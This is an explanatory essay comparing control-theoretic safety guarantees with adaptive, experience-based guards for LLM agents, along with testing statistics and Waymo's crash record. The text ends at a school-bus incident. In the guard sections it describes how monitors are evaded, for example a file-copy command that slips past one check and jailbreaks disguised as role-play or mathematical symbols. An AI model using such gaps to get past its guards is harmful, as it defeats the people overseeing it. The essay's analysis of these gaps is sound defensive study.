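# Why safety learned from experience gives no guarantee in advance, and what control-theoretic verification offers instead

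## What it means to guarantee safety in advance

A prior guarantee of safety is a statement, justified before a system meets a risk, that the system will avoid harm as long as certain listed assumptions hold. The harm may be a collision, an overheated reactor or a deleted file, and the guarantee may hold always or only with a stated probability. "Prior" refers to time here, not to the prior probabilities of Bayesian statistics. Many methods for producing such guarantees come from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer systems by feedback. Computer scientists have developed related methods, called formal verification.

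Much of the safety that people rely on comes instead from experience. Designers build a system, test it, watch it fail or nearly fail, and change it. This kind of safety is empirically adaptive, meaning that people or the system itself update the system or its guards based on incidents, feedback or tests, and measure how well the result performs without proving anything about it. According to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), current work on the safety of AI-based systems relies mainly on reactive measures such as extensive testing, monitoring during operation and analysis after failures.

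A recent example is EVOLVE, a defence for software agents that run on large language models. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, designed it to write a small checking program when an agent's plan looks dangerous, merge that program with related ones from earlier cases, audit the result and keep it for reuse. EVOLVE achieved F1 scores of 0.86 to 0.92 across three benchmarks, well above the rival defences they tested. F1 is a number between 0 and 1 that combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of dangers caught. These scores measure how EVOLVE did on the benchmark cases, and no theorem guarantees that it will do as well on new ones.

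### A vehicle and an obstacle

Suppose a car is travelling at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance d. Control theorists call the system being controlled the plant, which here consists of the car, its brakes and the road. The controller is whatever chooses the actions, which could be a formula, a neural network, a language model or a human driver. The state is a list of quantities that are enough to predict what happens next, here the pair (d, v), and the action is how hard the controller brakes. The disturbance covers other influences, which in *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) include wind, motor wear and errors in the mathematical model.

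Writing x for the state, u for the action, w for the disturbance and t for the time step gives

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))

The function f is the model, a mathematical description of how the plant responds to actions and disturbances. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) start their survey, *Safe Learning in Robotics*, from essentially the same equation and note that it fits many common robots, including quadrotors, mechanical arms and ground vehicles.

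For the car, let u run from 0 (no braking) to 1 (full braking), and let w be the deceleration that full braking produces on the road at that moment. Until the car stops, each step of Δ seconds reduces the speed v by w·u·Δ and the distance by v·Δ − ½·w·u·Δ². If the designer has grounds to think that full braking always yields between 5 and 9 m/s², that interval becomes the disturbance set, the range of outside influences and model errors that the proof must allow for. Its lower end, 5 m/s², is the guaranteed braking, a.

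A deceleration of 5 m/s² is realistic. The Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 98/00* (2021), which incorporates the United Nations regulation on automatic emergency braking, requires the system to command a deceleration of at least 5.0 m/s² once it detects a possible collision with a car ahead. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026) use the same value in a similar worked example in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*.

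What remains is the specification, the formal statement of what counts as safe. It usually takes the form of a set of unsafe states that the system must never enter, and for the car that set, F, contains every state in which d is below zero. A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v takes v/a seconds to stop and averages v/2 on the way, so it covers v²/(2a) metres. With only the guaranteed braking to count on, it can stop in time only if

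d ≥ v²/(2a)

At 20 m/s, which is 72 km/h, and 5 m/s², stopping takes four seconds and 40 metres.

This inequality rules out more states than those in the unsafe set. A car 30 metres from an obstacle at 20 m/s has not hit anything, but if its brakes give only 5 m/s², it will reach the obstacle at 10 m/s even under full braking. Hess and colleagues call such positions potential collision states. In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) treat them as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control, because an action that breaks no rule now can leave the controller with no safe action later. They apply the same idea to conversation. A chatbot that recommends "a bowl" to a child who is cooking has done no harm yet, but the child may go on to put a metal bowl in the microwave. In their formalism, the person's possible responses have the same role as the road has for the car.

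### "Every", and the weaker words

A guarantee for the whole system can now take its full form. Let X₀ be the set of allowed starting states and W the disturbance set. Then, under a given controller,

for every x(0) in X₀, every sequence w(0), w(1), w(2), … in W, and every t ≥ 0: x(t) is not in F.

The guarantee is that if the system starts in X₀ and the disturbances stay in W, it never becomes unsafe. In the example, X₀ contains the states with d ≥ v²/(2a), W is the interval from 5 to 9, and the controller brakes fully from the start. We only need to prove safety for a deceleration of 5, the worst value in W, because any higher value stops the car sooner. A line of algebra therefore covers infinitely many possible drives without anyone having to test them. Control theorists generalise such inequalities into barrier functions, which limit how fast a system may approach the edge of its safe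 region.

A single rule for choosing actions has to work against every disturbance in the set. The rule can depend on what has already happened, but not on future disturbances. Digital controllers also choose actions only at intervals. At ten decisions a second, a car travelling at 20 m/s covers two metres between decisions, so a controller that waits for the 40-metre mark may measure 41 metres and then 39. Hsu and colleagues warn that a proof in discrete steps doesn't cover what happens between them, and a designer has to close that gap separately.

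Replacing "every" with something weaker changes what the statement excludes.

| Wording | Condition | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Every run, every time | x(t) ∉ F for all t and all w in W | Nothing, while the assumptions hold |
| With probability 1 − ε over the whole run | P(x(t) ∉ F for all t) ≥ 1 − ε | Failure in up to a fraction ε of runs |
| With probability 1 − ε at each step | P(x(t) ∉ F) ≥ 1 − ε for each t | Failures that add up over a long run |
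| On average | Expected total of a safety cost ≤ a fixed budget | Any single violation, if the rest of the run makes up for it |
| In the tests so far | x(t) ∉ F in the N runs observed | Run N + 1 |

The two probabilistic rows look similar but can give very different guarantees. At ten steps a second, an hour of driving has 36,000 steps. If the chance of staying safe is 0.9999 at each step and failures at different steps are independent, the chance of an hour without any failure is under 3 per cent. A limit on average cost can be an even weaker guarantee. Suppose the safety cost is the car's stopping distance minus its distance from the traffic ahead, in metres. A car at 20 m/s that needs 40 metres to stop, and spends half its time 60 metres from the traffic and half 20 metres away, has an average cost of zero. It meets a budget of zero even though, for half the journey, it could not stop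 in time if the traffic stopped.

Bounding the probability of failure over the whole run avoids both problems, but Hsu and colleagues point out that a system can fail systematically in certain rare conditions and still pass as "statistically safe". If one approach in ten thousand happens on wet leaves and the car crashes only on wet leaves, but every time, it still satisfies the condition with ε = 0.0001. They consider probabilistic guarantees appropriate where uncertainty is high and the stakes are limited, as with a robot vacuum cleaner, and much less so for cars.

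Unlike the other rows, the last row covers only a finite past and contains no claim about what the system will do. *Science of Safe AI* (2025) documents a workshop sponsored by the US National Science Foundation where participants listed miles driven without an accident among the current definitions of safety, alongside sets of safe states. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference between past results and future behavior with ChatGPT. OpenAI evaluated it over several months, and users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

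### Grades of safety

Brunke and colleagues, who combine machine learning with control, have turned these differences into a three-level scale. They express each safety requirement as a function c of state, action and disturbance that must not rise above zero. For the car, c could be v²/(2a) − d.

- **Level III, hard constraints.** c ≤ 0 at every time step, for every requirement.
- **Level II, probabilistic constraints.** c ≤ 0 with at least a stated probability p at each time step. With p = 1 this coincides with Level III.
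- **Level I, soft constraints.** The design encourages c ≤ 0. It may allow an overshoot and charge a penalty for it, or it may limit only the expected total of c over a run.

So a promise that holds "on average" belongs to the lowest level, however exact its mathematics. Systems often mix levels. For example, limits on what a robot's motor can deliver are typically hard, while limits on where the robot may go can be soft. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats these three levels, soft, probabilistic and hard, as the common division in its field.

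The best point on the scale depends on the application. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation is catastrophic, as with collisions, aircraft attitude or voltage limits in a power grid. Hard constraints require an accurate model, and they make the system cautious, sometimes so cautious that it is of little use. Soft constraints suit training in simulation, preferences that are not physical limits, and violations from which the system can recover, such as going slightly too fast. The review advises training with soft constraints and adding a hard filter on the actions when the system is in use.

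Prior guarantees, as defined above, cover the hard level and probabilistic statements derived from stated assumptions before the system is in use. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) sets the same boundary when it describes AI systems that are guaranteed to meet their specification, or to meet it with a guaranteed probability.

### Three common confusions

**A guarantee made in advance still has conditions.** It sets out when a particular system will avoid a particular class of failures. Critics sometimes object that guarantees aim at absolute safety, which nobody can have, but Hsu and colleagues call this a fundamental misinterpretation. Engineers call the conditions for which they design a system its operational design domain, which can include the weather, the type of road and the behaviour of other people. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable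 Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) also accept that absolute safety is impossible, because a car hemmed in by traffic can do nothing to stop the others from hitting it. They therefore seek to guarantee that a self-driving car never *causes* an accident, a narrower promise that a designer might be able to keep. The braking rule is limited too. Its requirement that the system be active applies only between 10 and 60 km/h, so it does not cover the car in the example, which is travelling at 72 km/h.

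**A system can change itself as it runs and still have a proven guarantee.** Adaptive control provided such guarantees long before the present interest in machine learning. The engineer knows the form of the equations but not some of the numbers in them, such as the weight of a load, and the controller revises its estimate of those numbers while it works. Brunke and colleagues describe how engineers use a Lyapunov function, a kind of energy measure for the system, to guarantee that the system stays stable while the estimate changes. Stability alone does not guarantee safety, since a system may settle somewhere dangerous, but the system is safe if the region in which it provably stays contains no unsafe states. The guarantee depends on the unknown having the form the engineer assumed. A controller that never adapts can still be wholly empirical, if a company ships it because it passed the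 tests.

**Guarantees depend on the model.** Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis*, defines verification as proof that the model satisfies the specification, and Dalrymple and colleagues likewise define their guarantees relative to a world model. Neither definition covers how well the model matches the actual road. If full braking yields only 4 m/s² on some stretch, a car that starts to brake at 40 metres reaches the obstacle at about 9 m/s. The algebra is still correct, but the deceleration it assumed was wrong. The regulation's 5.0 m/s² can fail in the same way, because it is a requirement on the brakes, and on ice the tyres don't have enough grip to achieve that deceleration. The regulation's introduction states that vehicles cannot achieve the required performance in all conditions, and lists road adhesion and weather among the reasons.

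### Two drivers

Suppose two people drive at 20 m/s behind traffic that might stop instantly. The example ignores reaction time, which would add 20 metres per second of delay for both. The first driver starts with a following distance of 20 metres and drops back a little after each near miss, until the near misses cease at 35 metres. The second assumes the brakes will provide a deceleration of at least 5 m/s², a figure that itself needs justification, and calculates a following distance of 40 metres.

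On dry roads, where the brakes give 7 m/s², stopping takes just under 29 metres and both drivers are safe. Over a year of such driving, the only difference between them would be that the learner uses the road slightly more efficiently. On a day when the brakes give exactly 5 m/s², the driver who computed the distance stops with no room to spare, while the driver who learned it hits the car in front at about 7 m/s. The learner had found a distance suited to dry roads from near misses on dry roads, with no indication that it applied only there.

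On ice, where the cars brake at only 2 m/s², both drivers crash. But the driver who computed a distance could have known beforehand that ice fell outside the assumption and worked out that it requires 100 metres. Experience can also have advantages over the formula. Worse frights might have led the learner to settle on 60 metres, which is safer than the computed distance, and a habit formed in real traffic can compensate for slow reactions or worn tyres that the formula omits. But it is hard to tell from near misses how much the habit compensates. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raise this problem about developers who count how often a human has to take over from a self-driving car. They argue that the relation between "almost an accident" and an accident probably doesn't hold in the difficult, rare cases.

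## How systems learn safety from experience

Software can follow a loop similar to that of the driver who drops back after each near miss. The systems described here protect agents, which are language models that use tools to run commands, move files, send messages or make payments. A guard, or guardrail, is a separate component that reads what an agent is about to do and allows or blocks it. Part of an adaptive guard changes as cases come in.

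### From one case to a stored rule

The loop has six steps. The guard encounters a risky action, classifies the risk, writes a rule or check for it, stores the check, retrieves it when a similar action comes up, and revises it. EVOLVE, the defence described earlier, revised its check for sensitive files in this way. The first version, which Yang and colleagues print in full, raises an alarm if the agent's action contains one of five commands for reading or searching files and a word such as "confidential" or "password" also appears. The revised version adds private keys, the folders where login credentials usually sit, and attempts to send a file's contents elsewhere. But it still relies on a list, and neither version's list of commands includes cp, the ordinary command for copying a file. An agent that copies a password file therefore gets past this check, and another check, or the language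 model that makes the final decision, would have to catch it.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, write the loop as an equation. In slightly simplified form, let A(t) be everything the system retains at step t, including model parameters, memory, tools and workflows. After a task the system proposes possible changes, selects one of them, δ(t), which may be no change at all, and commits it:

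A(t+1) = U(A(t), δ(t))

The braking rule in the car example stayed the same as the state changed, but here the rules themselves change, so anything proved about A(t) must be proved again for A(t+1) unless the update is built to preserve it. Chen and colleagues also warn that success on one task shows only that a change is useful, and that the change may be unsafe to reuse elsewhere. A remark that is harmless in one conversation can become dangerous once an agent stores it permanently, and more so if the agent turns it into a standing rule.

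*AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) is an early guard of this kind. It uses two copies of a language model and a shared memory of safety checks. One copy retrieves the checks stored for similar actions and edits, merges or adds to them. The other carries out the checks and deletes any that are redundant, wrong or too strict. On a benchmark of safety rules for web agents, AGrail with the small model GPT-4o-mini scored 67.9 out of 100 without memory, 70.9 with a memory filled on training cases and then frozen, and 84.1 when the memory kept changing during the test. Most of the gain came from continuing to adapt, including on types of website absent from the training cases, where the three scores were 65.9, 68.0 and 77.8.

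### EVOLVE

EVOLVE divides the loop into four stages.

- **Generation.** A language model reads the user's request, the agent's planned actions and a library of known risks. It names the risk, adding a new category if none fits, and decides whether the case needs a tool. If so, it writes a short Python function that takes the request and the action as text and returns "true" when it detects the risk.
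- **Reuse.** EVOLVE searches its library for tools in the same risk category. If a language model finds one that does a similar job, it merges the two.
- **Audit.** EVOLVE runs the tool in an isolated environment, or has a language model simulate the run. A language model then inspects the code for errors of logic and for ten kinds of security flaw, such as command injection, where text from an outsider ends up running as a command.
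- **Refinement.** A tool that fails the audit goes back for repair, up to three times, and EVOLVE discards it if it still fails. EVOLVE can also rewrite an unsafe plan. In a simulated house, it replaced putting a phone in the microwave with putting it on a table.

The published algorithm has no step that gives EVOLVE feedback on whether its verdict was right. Its experience consists of cases that its own language model classified as risky enough to need a tool, so a danger the model misses produces no tool.

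Yang and colleagues tested EVOLVE on three benchmarks with four language models, and it came first in all 12 combinations. On RJudge, a set of 571 records of agent behaviour, its F1 score averaged 0.91 across the four models, compared with 0.83 for the best rival. The averages were 0.88 and 0.82 on ASSEBench, and 0.90 and 0.64 on AgentHarm, which consists of harmful and harmless requests to agents.

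With precision P, the share of alarms that were right, and recall R, the share of unsafe cases caught, the score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

On AgentHarm with GPT-4o, EVOLVE raised no false alarms (P = 1.00) and caught 82.4 per cent of the harmful tasks (R = 0.824). Its F1 score was high, at 0.90, even though it missed more than one harmful task in six. Across the four models, it missed between 15 and 18 per cent of harmful tasks.

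On RJudge, EVOLVE's performance depended far more on fresh reasoning about each case than on its library of earlier tools. Yang and colleagues removed parts of the system and ran it again. Replacing the open-ended analysis of each case with a fixed list of risk categories cut F1 from 0.91 to 0.64, while removing the retrieval and merging of earlier tools cut it only to 0.89.

Another experiment compared GPT-4o with and without the frozen library on 252 cases. The library raised accuracy from 62.7 to 78.2 per cent but recall only from 98.1 to 98.7 per cent, so the tools mainly prevented false alarms. EVOLVE had built the library while working through the same cases, so the test gives little evidence about new ones. A test on a robotic arm gives better evidence of transfer. EVOLVE blocked instructions to swing a knife and to drop a block on someone, although its library came from text tasks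 and contained neither risk.

### Learning from reports and outcomes

Other guards do receive corrections. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) leaves the underlying guard unchanged and adds a memory of written rules, which a language model derives from users' reports of mistakes. Some rules are broad, such as the rule that sharing public information is appropriate even for people in confidential roles. Others are local and cover areas where similar cases have had opposite right answers.

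One mistaken report could produce a bad broad rule, so LiSA waits for evidence. It counts the cases that support a rule, s, and those that contradict it, c, and treats the rule's true accuracy as an unknown with the probability distribution Beta(1+s, 1+c). The guard uses the rule only if the 5th percentile of that distribution is at least 0.55. With no contradictions, the percentile is

0.05^(1/(s+1))

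This comes to 0.22 after one supporting case, 0.549 after four and 0.61 after five, so a rule needs five supporting cases. With one contradiction, it needs about seven.

Kim and colleagues simulated five to ten days of use, with 50 or 60 requests a day and corrections only when the guard made a mistake. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "allow" and "refuse", on separate test cases. Across three benchmarks, it rose from 0.818 without adaptation to 0.962 with LiSA. When they reversed a random 20 per cent of the corrections to simulate user mistakes, LiSA scored 0.917 with its evidence threshold and 0.854 without it.

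LiSA also includes a theorem that the expected error of a broad rule that passes the threshold is at most (1 − 0.55) + 0.05, or 50 per cent. This bound is loose, since a rule with five supporting cases and no contradictions has an expected error of one in seven under the same assumptions. It also applies only to single rules, and Kim and colleagues say it is not a guarantee for the whole guard. A later section covers filters with computed risk bounds, which aim for a stronger result.

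LiSA's rules are sentences that a language model must interpret. Le (2026) points out that this can make decisions inconsistent, so *VEPA* stores learned rules as executable logic instead. A language model proposes changes that should fix new failures without undoing earlier correct decisions, and VEPA activates a verified rule only once enough evidence supports it. The rule then gives the same answer whenever the input is the same, but whether it is the right rule still depends on the failures seen so far.

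*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) revises an agent's harness after every task and retrains a guard, a small language model, less often. The harness is the material around the agent: safety instructions, memory, procedures for recurring situations, permissions and a policy for using the guard's verdicts. SafeCoEvo retrains the guard on accumulated cases, penalizing missed dangers more than false alarms. In the main experiment, the first retraining came after 512 tasks.

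With SafeCoEvo, 14.0 per cent of tasks in a stream of 1,024 ended in an unsafe outcome, compared with 24.1 per cent for the best rival (which also adapts), 28.4 per cent for SafeCoEvo with learning switched off, and 74.7 per cent for the agent with no protection. Task success was also higher, at 76.1 per cent against the rival's 63.9, so SafeCoEvo wasn't simply blocking more. However, it received the benchmark's official verdict after each task, an advantage few deployed agents would have.

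Cheng and colleagues then froze the system and tested it on 300 held-out tasks. On 200 tasks involving deliberate attacks, learning cut unsafe outcomes from 20 per cent to zero. On 100 tasks about other safety risks, learning raised the rate from 17 to 23 per cent, and further training of the guard only brought it back to 17. The rise was only six tasks and may be partly due to chance, but learning still gave no benefit against these other risks.

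### The case for adaptation

The argument for adaptation starts from the fact that every proof of safety needs a specification, and nobody can write a complete one for an agent that takes instructions in ordinary language and works with files, websites and bank accounts. *AutoSpec* (2026) describes verification before deployment as intractable in such settings. Developers also keep changing the agent after the rules are fixed, by updating the model, connecting new tools and revising the prompts. And what is acceptable often depends on local norms. Kim et al. give the example of coworkers who share information for routine coordination, which is fine until it includes a client's insurance details that the recipient has no clear need to know.

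Threats also change. According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), as companies improve a model's safety training, attackers may look for new prompts that get round it, known as jailbreaks, and successful ones then spread on social platforms. Harmless requests change too, so a guard that isn't updated can start to both miss attacks and block harmless requests. Yang and colleagues compare adaptive defence to how societies deal with fraud. Nobody foresaw every scheme, but repeated losses led institutions to adopt general protections such as multi-factor verification.

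This argument is serious, and better proofs don't resolve it, because a theorem about specified hazards covers only those hazards. An adaptive guard can at least add a hazard to its rules soon after someone notices it.

The best evidence that this works in practice comes from a commercial guard that the security company Sangfor uses to screen conversations with language models. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Sangfor or interned there, describe it in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*. When a new threat gets through, staff confirm it and supply at least 30 examples. Language models turn these into about 4,000 training cases, and the system retrains the guard on a selection of them together with the cases kept from earlier rounds. A round takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 when staff worked by hand. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14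 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data.

Ming and colleagues followed six of the threats in detail. The table lists F1 scores, multiplied by 100, in the order the threats arrived.

| Threat | Original guard | Just before its own round | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
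| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Harmful requests framed as role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Requests disguised in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

The last column shows how well adaptation can work. The guard also scored between 92 and 97 on unseen published versions of the three disguise techniques, so it had learned more than its training examples. The middle column shows that learning from earlier threats raised the score on a later one by only 3 to 11 points, while the later threat's own round added between 11 and 74. Each of those rounds began because the guard had let the threat through to a customer's system. A day's delay may be tolerable for a chatbot that gives gambling advice, but the first case may already do serious harm if an agent can empty a bank account.

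### Averages and auditors

All these scores are averages over particular samples, so they depend on what the samples contain. ShieldAgent, a fixed guard that Yang and colleagues used for comparison, scored 0.83 on RJudge and 0.18 on AgentHarm. Yang and colleagues attribute such swings to fixed defences being rigid, but AGrail, which adapts, also scored as low as 0.18 on AgentHarm, so adapting is evidently not enough. EVOLVE was much steadier, though with GPT-4o its F1 still ranged from over 0.92 on programming tasks to 0.83 on smart-device tasks.

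The order of the cases also matters. When Yang and colleagues presented easy cases first, EVOLVE's accuracy was almost perfect until the hard ones arrived, then fell, and recovered later as it built more tools. Judging it on the early cases alone would have overstated its accuracy. The results show that these guards made fewer errors than their rivals on the cases tested, often by a wide margin. They do not bound the error rate on a hazard that the cases don't represent, and a later section explains why.

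The checking inside the loop is also empirical. More than 20 per cent of the tools that EVOLVE first generated with DeepSeek and GPT-4o contained vulnerabilities, even though the models had instructions to avoid them. For GPT-4o's tools for smart devices, the figure reached 50 per cent. Auditing cut the share of risky tools in programming tasks with DeepSeek from 44.78 to 8.20 per cent, but a language model both did the auditing and measured the improvement.

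Yang and colleagues therefore asked four security researchers to inspect samples of 120 tools from each benchmark. The researchers found 25 to 32 vulnerable tools per sample before repair and 7 to 10 after it, close to the language model's counts. Repair therefore reduced the number of vulnerable tools but did not eliminate them. The audit's verdicts on tools and EVOLVE's final decisions on actions also rely on a language model's judgement, which agreed with human experts in 80 to 83 per cent of 450 sampled cases.

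A flaw that survives the audit can spread, because EVOLVE merges old tools into new ones. Chen and colleagues note that scores for blocking an attack don't show whether a system repaired the stored cause or only stopped one event. They found little evidence in the work they surveyed on how to repair everything derived from a bad entry, or on whether the problem returns once the system resumes learning.

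## What a record of safe operation can prove

In one of the tests described above, SafeCoEvo got through 200 tasks involving deliberate attacks without a single unsafe outcome. No test can give a better result than that, and a short calculation shows how much it is worth. Suppose that every trial fails with the same unknown probability p and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95 per cent confidence, statisticians rule out every value of p for which a clean run would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. The borderline value satisfies

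(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent after 200 trials without a failure. At that rate, an agent that did 1,000 similar tasks a day could cause 15 unsafe outcomes. The rule also assumes that the system stays the same and that future tasks come from the same mix as the tests. An adaptive guard breaks the first assumption whenever it updates itself, and an attacker with a new method breaks the second.

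In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the same formula to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to drive without a failure to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that they are at least as safe as American drivers. The first row of the table is their example, and the other two follow from their formula and their figures for human drivers. The last column assumes 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

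| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 9 weeks |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 4 weeks |

These are lower limits, because real cars will have some failures. A single death raises the first figure to about 435 million miles. To measure a death rate of 1.09 to within 20 per cent, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries.

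### Rates too low to observe

Some industries require much lower failure rates. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

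In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for such a rate. Their example was a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, or one failure in about 10¹⁰ hours. The expected wait for the first failure is 1,141,550 years with one unit on test and 114 years with 10,000 units. They note that testers can rarely afford more than ten units of such expensive equipment. A single failure would also give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

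Simulating many copies of the system at once would shorten the wait. A million copies would be expected to produce the first failure in just over a year. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability… – 20 years on* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, but they point out that the simulation may be wrong, as may the program that decides whether each output was correct. They also argue that no single numerical limit applies to all software, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available for it.

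### Fixing failures as they appear

The discussion so far has assumed that the system doesn't change. Since the early 1970s, engineers have also studied programs that are run until they fail, repaired and run again. Reliability growth models use the intervals between failures to predict the failure rate of the latest version. This work is the closest older counterpart to the learning loop of guards such as EVOLVE.

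Butler and Finelli applied such a model to data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one of them, A1, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 in the course of removing six bugs. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms, which gives the rate p at which the kth bug shows itself:

ln p = 0.2358 − 1.415k

Each bug therefore appears about a quarter as often as the one before. A system that handles ten inputs a second receives 360,000 of them on a ten-hour mission, so to meet the target of 10⁻⁹ it can fail on at most 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ of its inputs. According to the model, bug 24 is rare enough to tolerate, but programmers have to find and remove the first 23. Bug 23 appears about once in 1.07 × 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it at ten inputs a second takes about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug takes between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

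Learning from failures slows down as failures become rarer. Common faults show up first, so early progress is fast and doesn't predict later progress well. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose total testing time grew almost twelvefold between its 40th and 130th failures, while its estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

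Most growth models also assume that repairs work. A repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no upper limit on how much worse it can make the program. They see only one way to become confident in a repair, which is to run the program for a long time without a failure arising from it. Part of the record of safe operation therefore has to be built up again after every fix. They also report evidence that, in some large systems with a long history of fixes, the next fix is as likely to do harm as good.

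### What prior belief can add

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and Bayesian statistics offers a way to count that knowledge. Littlewood and Strigini begin with an observer who knows nothing. If failures occur at a constant but unknown rate and the system has run for t₀ hours without one, such an observer should put the chance of another t hours without failure at

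t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one. To have the same chance of running 10⁹ more hours without a failure, it must already have run 10⁹ hours without one.

Prior belief improves these odds. In the simplest version of their formula, it acts like b extra hours of clean running:

(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)

Suppose a regulator wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure, and the developer can test it for only 1,000 hours. Then b, the part of the total that comes from the regulator's belief before testing, has to be 999,000 hours. The test contributes a thousandth of the total. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that the observer essentially has to start out believing what the test was supposed to establish.

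It is hard to justify a belief that strong. If a developer's method has worked on all ten previous projects, an observer who started with no opinion should still expect the eleventh to fail with probability 1/12, which is far above 10⁻⁹. Prior knowledge can help more when the target is modest. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes how fairly high initial confidence in a self-driving car could reduce the required test mileage to a feasible level.

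Mathematical proof is another possible reason to believe a system is safe. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, although they knew of no such problem at the time. In 2011, they complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. A proof can therefore support claims about failure rates too low for testing to confirm, but how much confidence it deserves is partly an empirical question.

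### Waymo's record

The strongest case for learning from operation comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Its June release, *From the road* (2026), covered more than 220 million driverless miles to the end of March and reported 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Waymo's *Safety Impact* page now covers 271.3 million miles, through June 2026, and reports a reduction of 95 per cent. There were also 82 per cent fewer crashes with any reported injury and 93 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians.

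The percentages imply about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance cannot explain such a gap, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for a count of three extends to just under nine, less than a sixth of the human figure. The human figure may also be too low, because Waymo did not correct it for crashes that nobody reported to the police.

In an independent study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police, and found 68 per cent fewer crashes and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers. The overall crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35 per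 cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS sorted the crashes itself, but relied on reports filed by the companies and on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. IIHS president David Harkey said that the present data collection system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

These results show that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than the average human driver in the places where they operate. The results cover surface streets in a few cities with little or no snow, and Waymo excludes freeways because it has driven too few miles on them. Waymo also says it hasn't driven enough to compare deaths. RAND's threshold of 275 million miles, which Waymo's 271 million nearly reaches, applies only if nobody dies. At the national rate, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the same distance. Under Kalra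 and Paddock's formula, a fleet can demonstrate its safety on injuries long before it can on deaths.

Waymo obtained this evidence by exposing people to the cars. The record didn't exist when the first passengers got in, so it could not have justified carrying them. Waymo uses the record as a check after the fact and approves new software through a separate safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough to release. Developers can limit the early risk by expanding in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method that ties each stage to a cautious prediction of future safety. The prediction improves as safe operation accumulates.

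There is also a good argument for accepting some risk. Waymo cites a RAND modelling study, which found that deploying self-driving cars slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. If so, insisting on proof first would lead to more deaths. But that argument concerns when to accept a risk, and it can't be used to work out in advance how large the risk is.

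### The school buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, then drove around the front of the bus, near students getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), records that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July.

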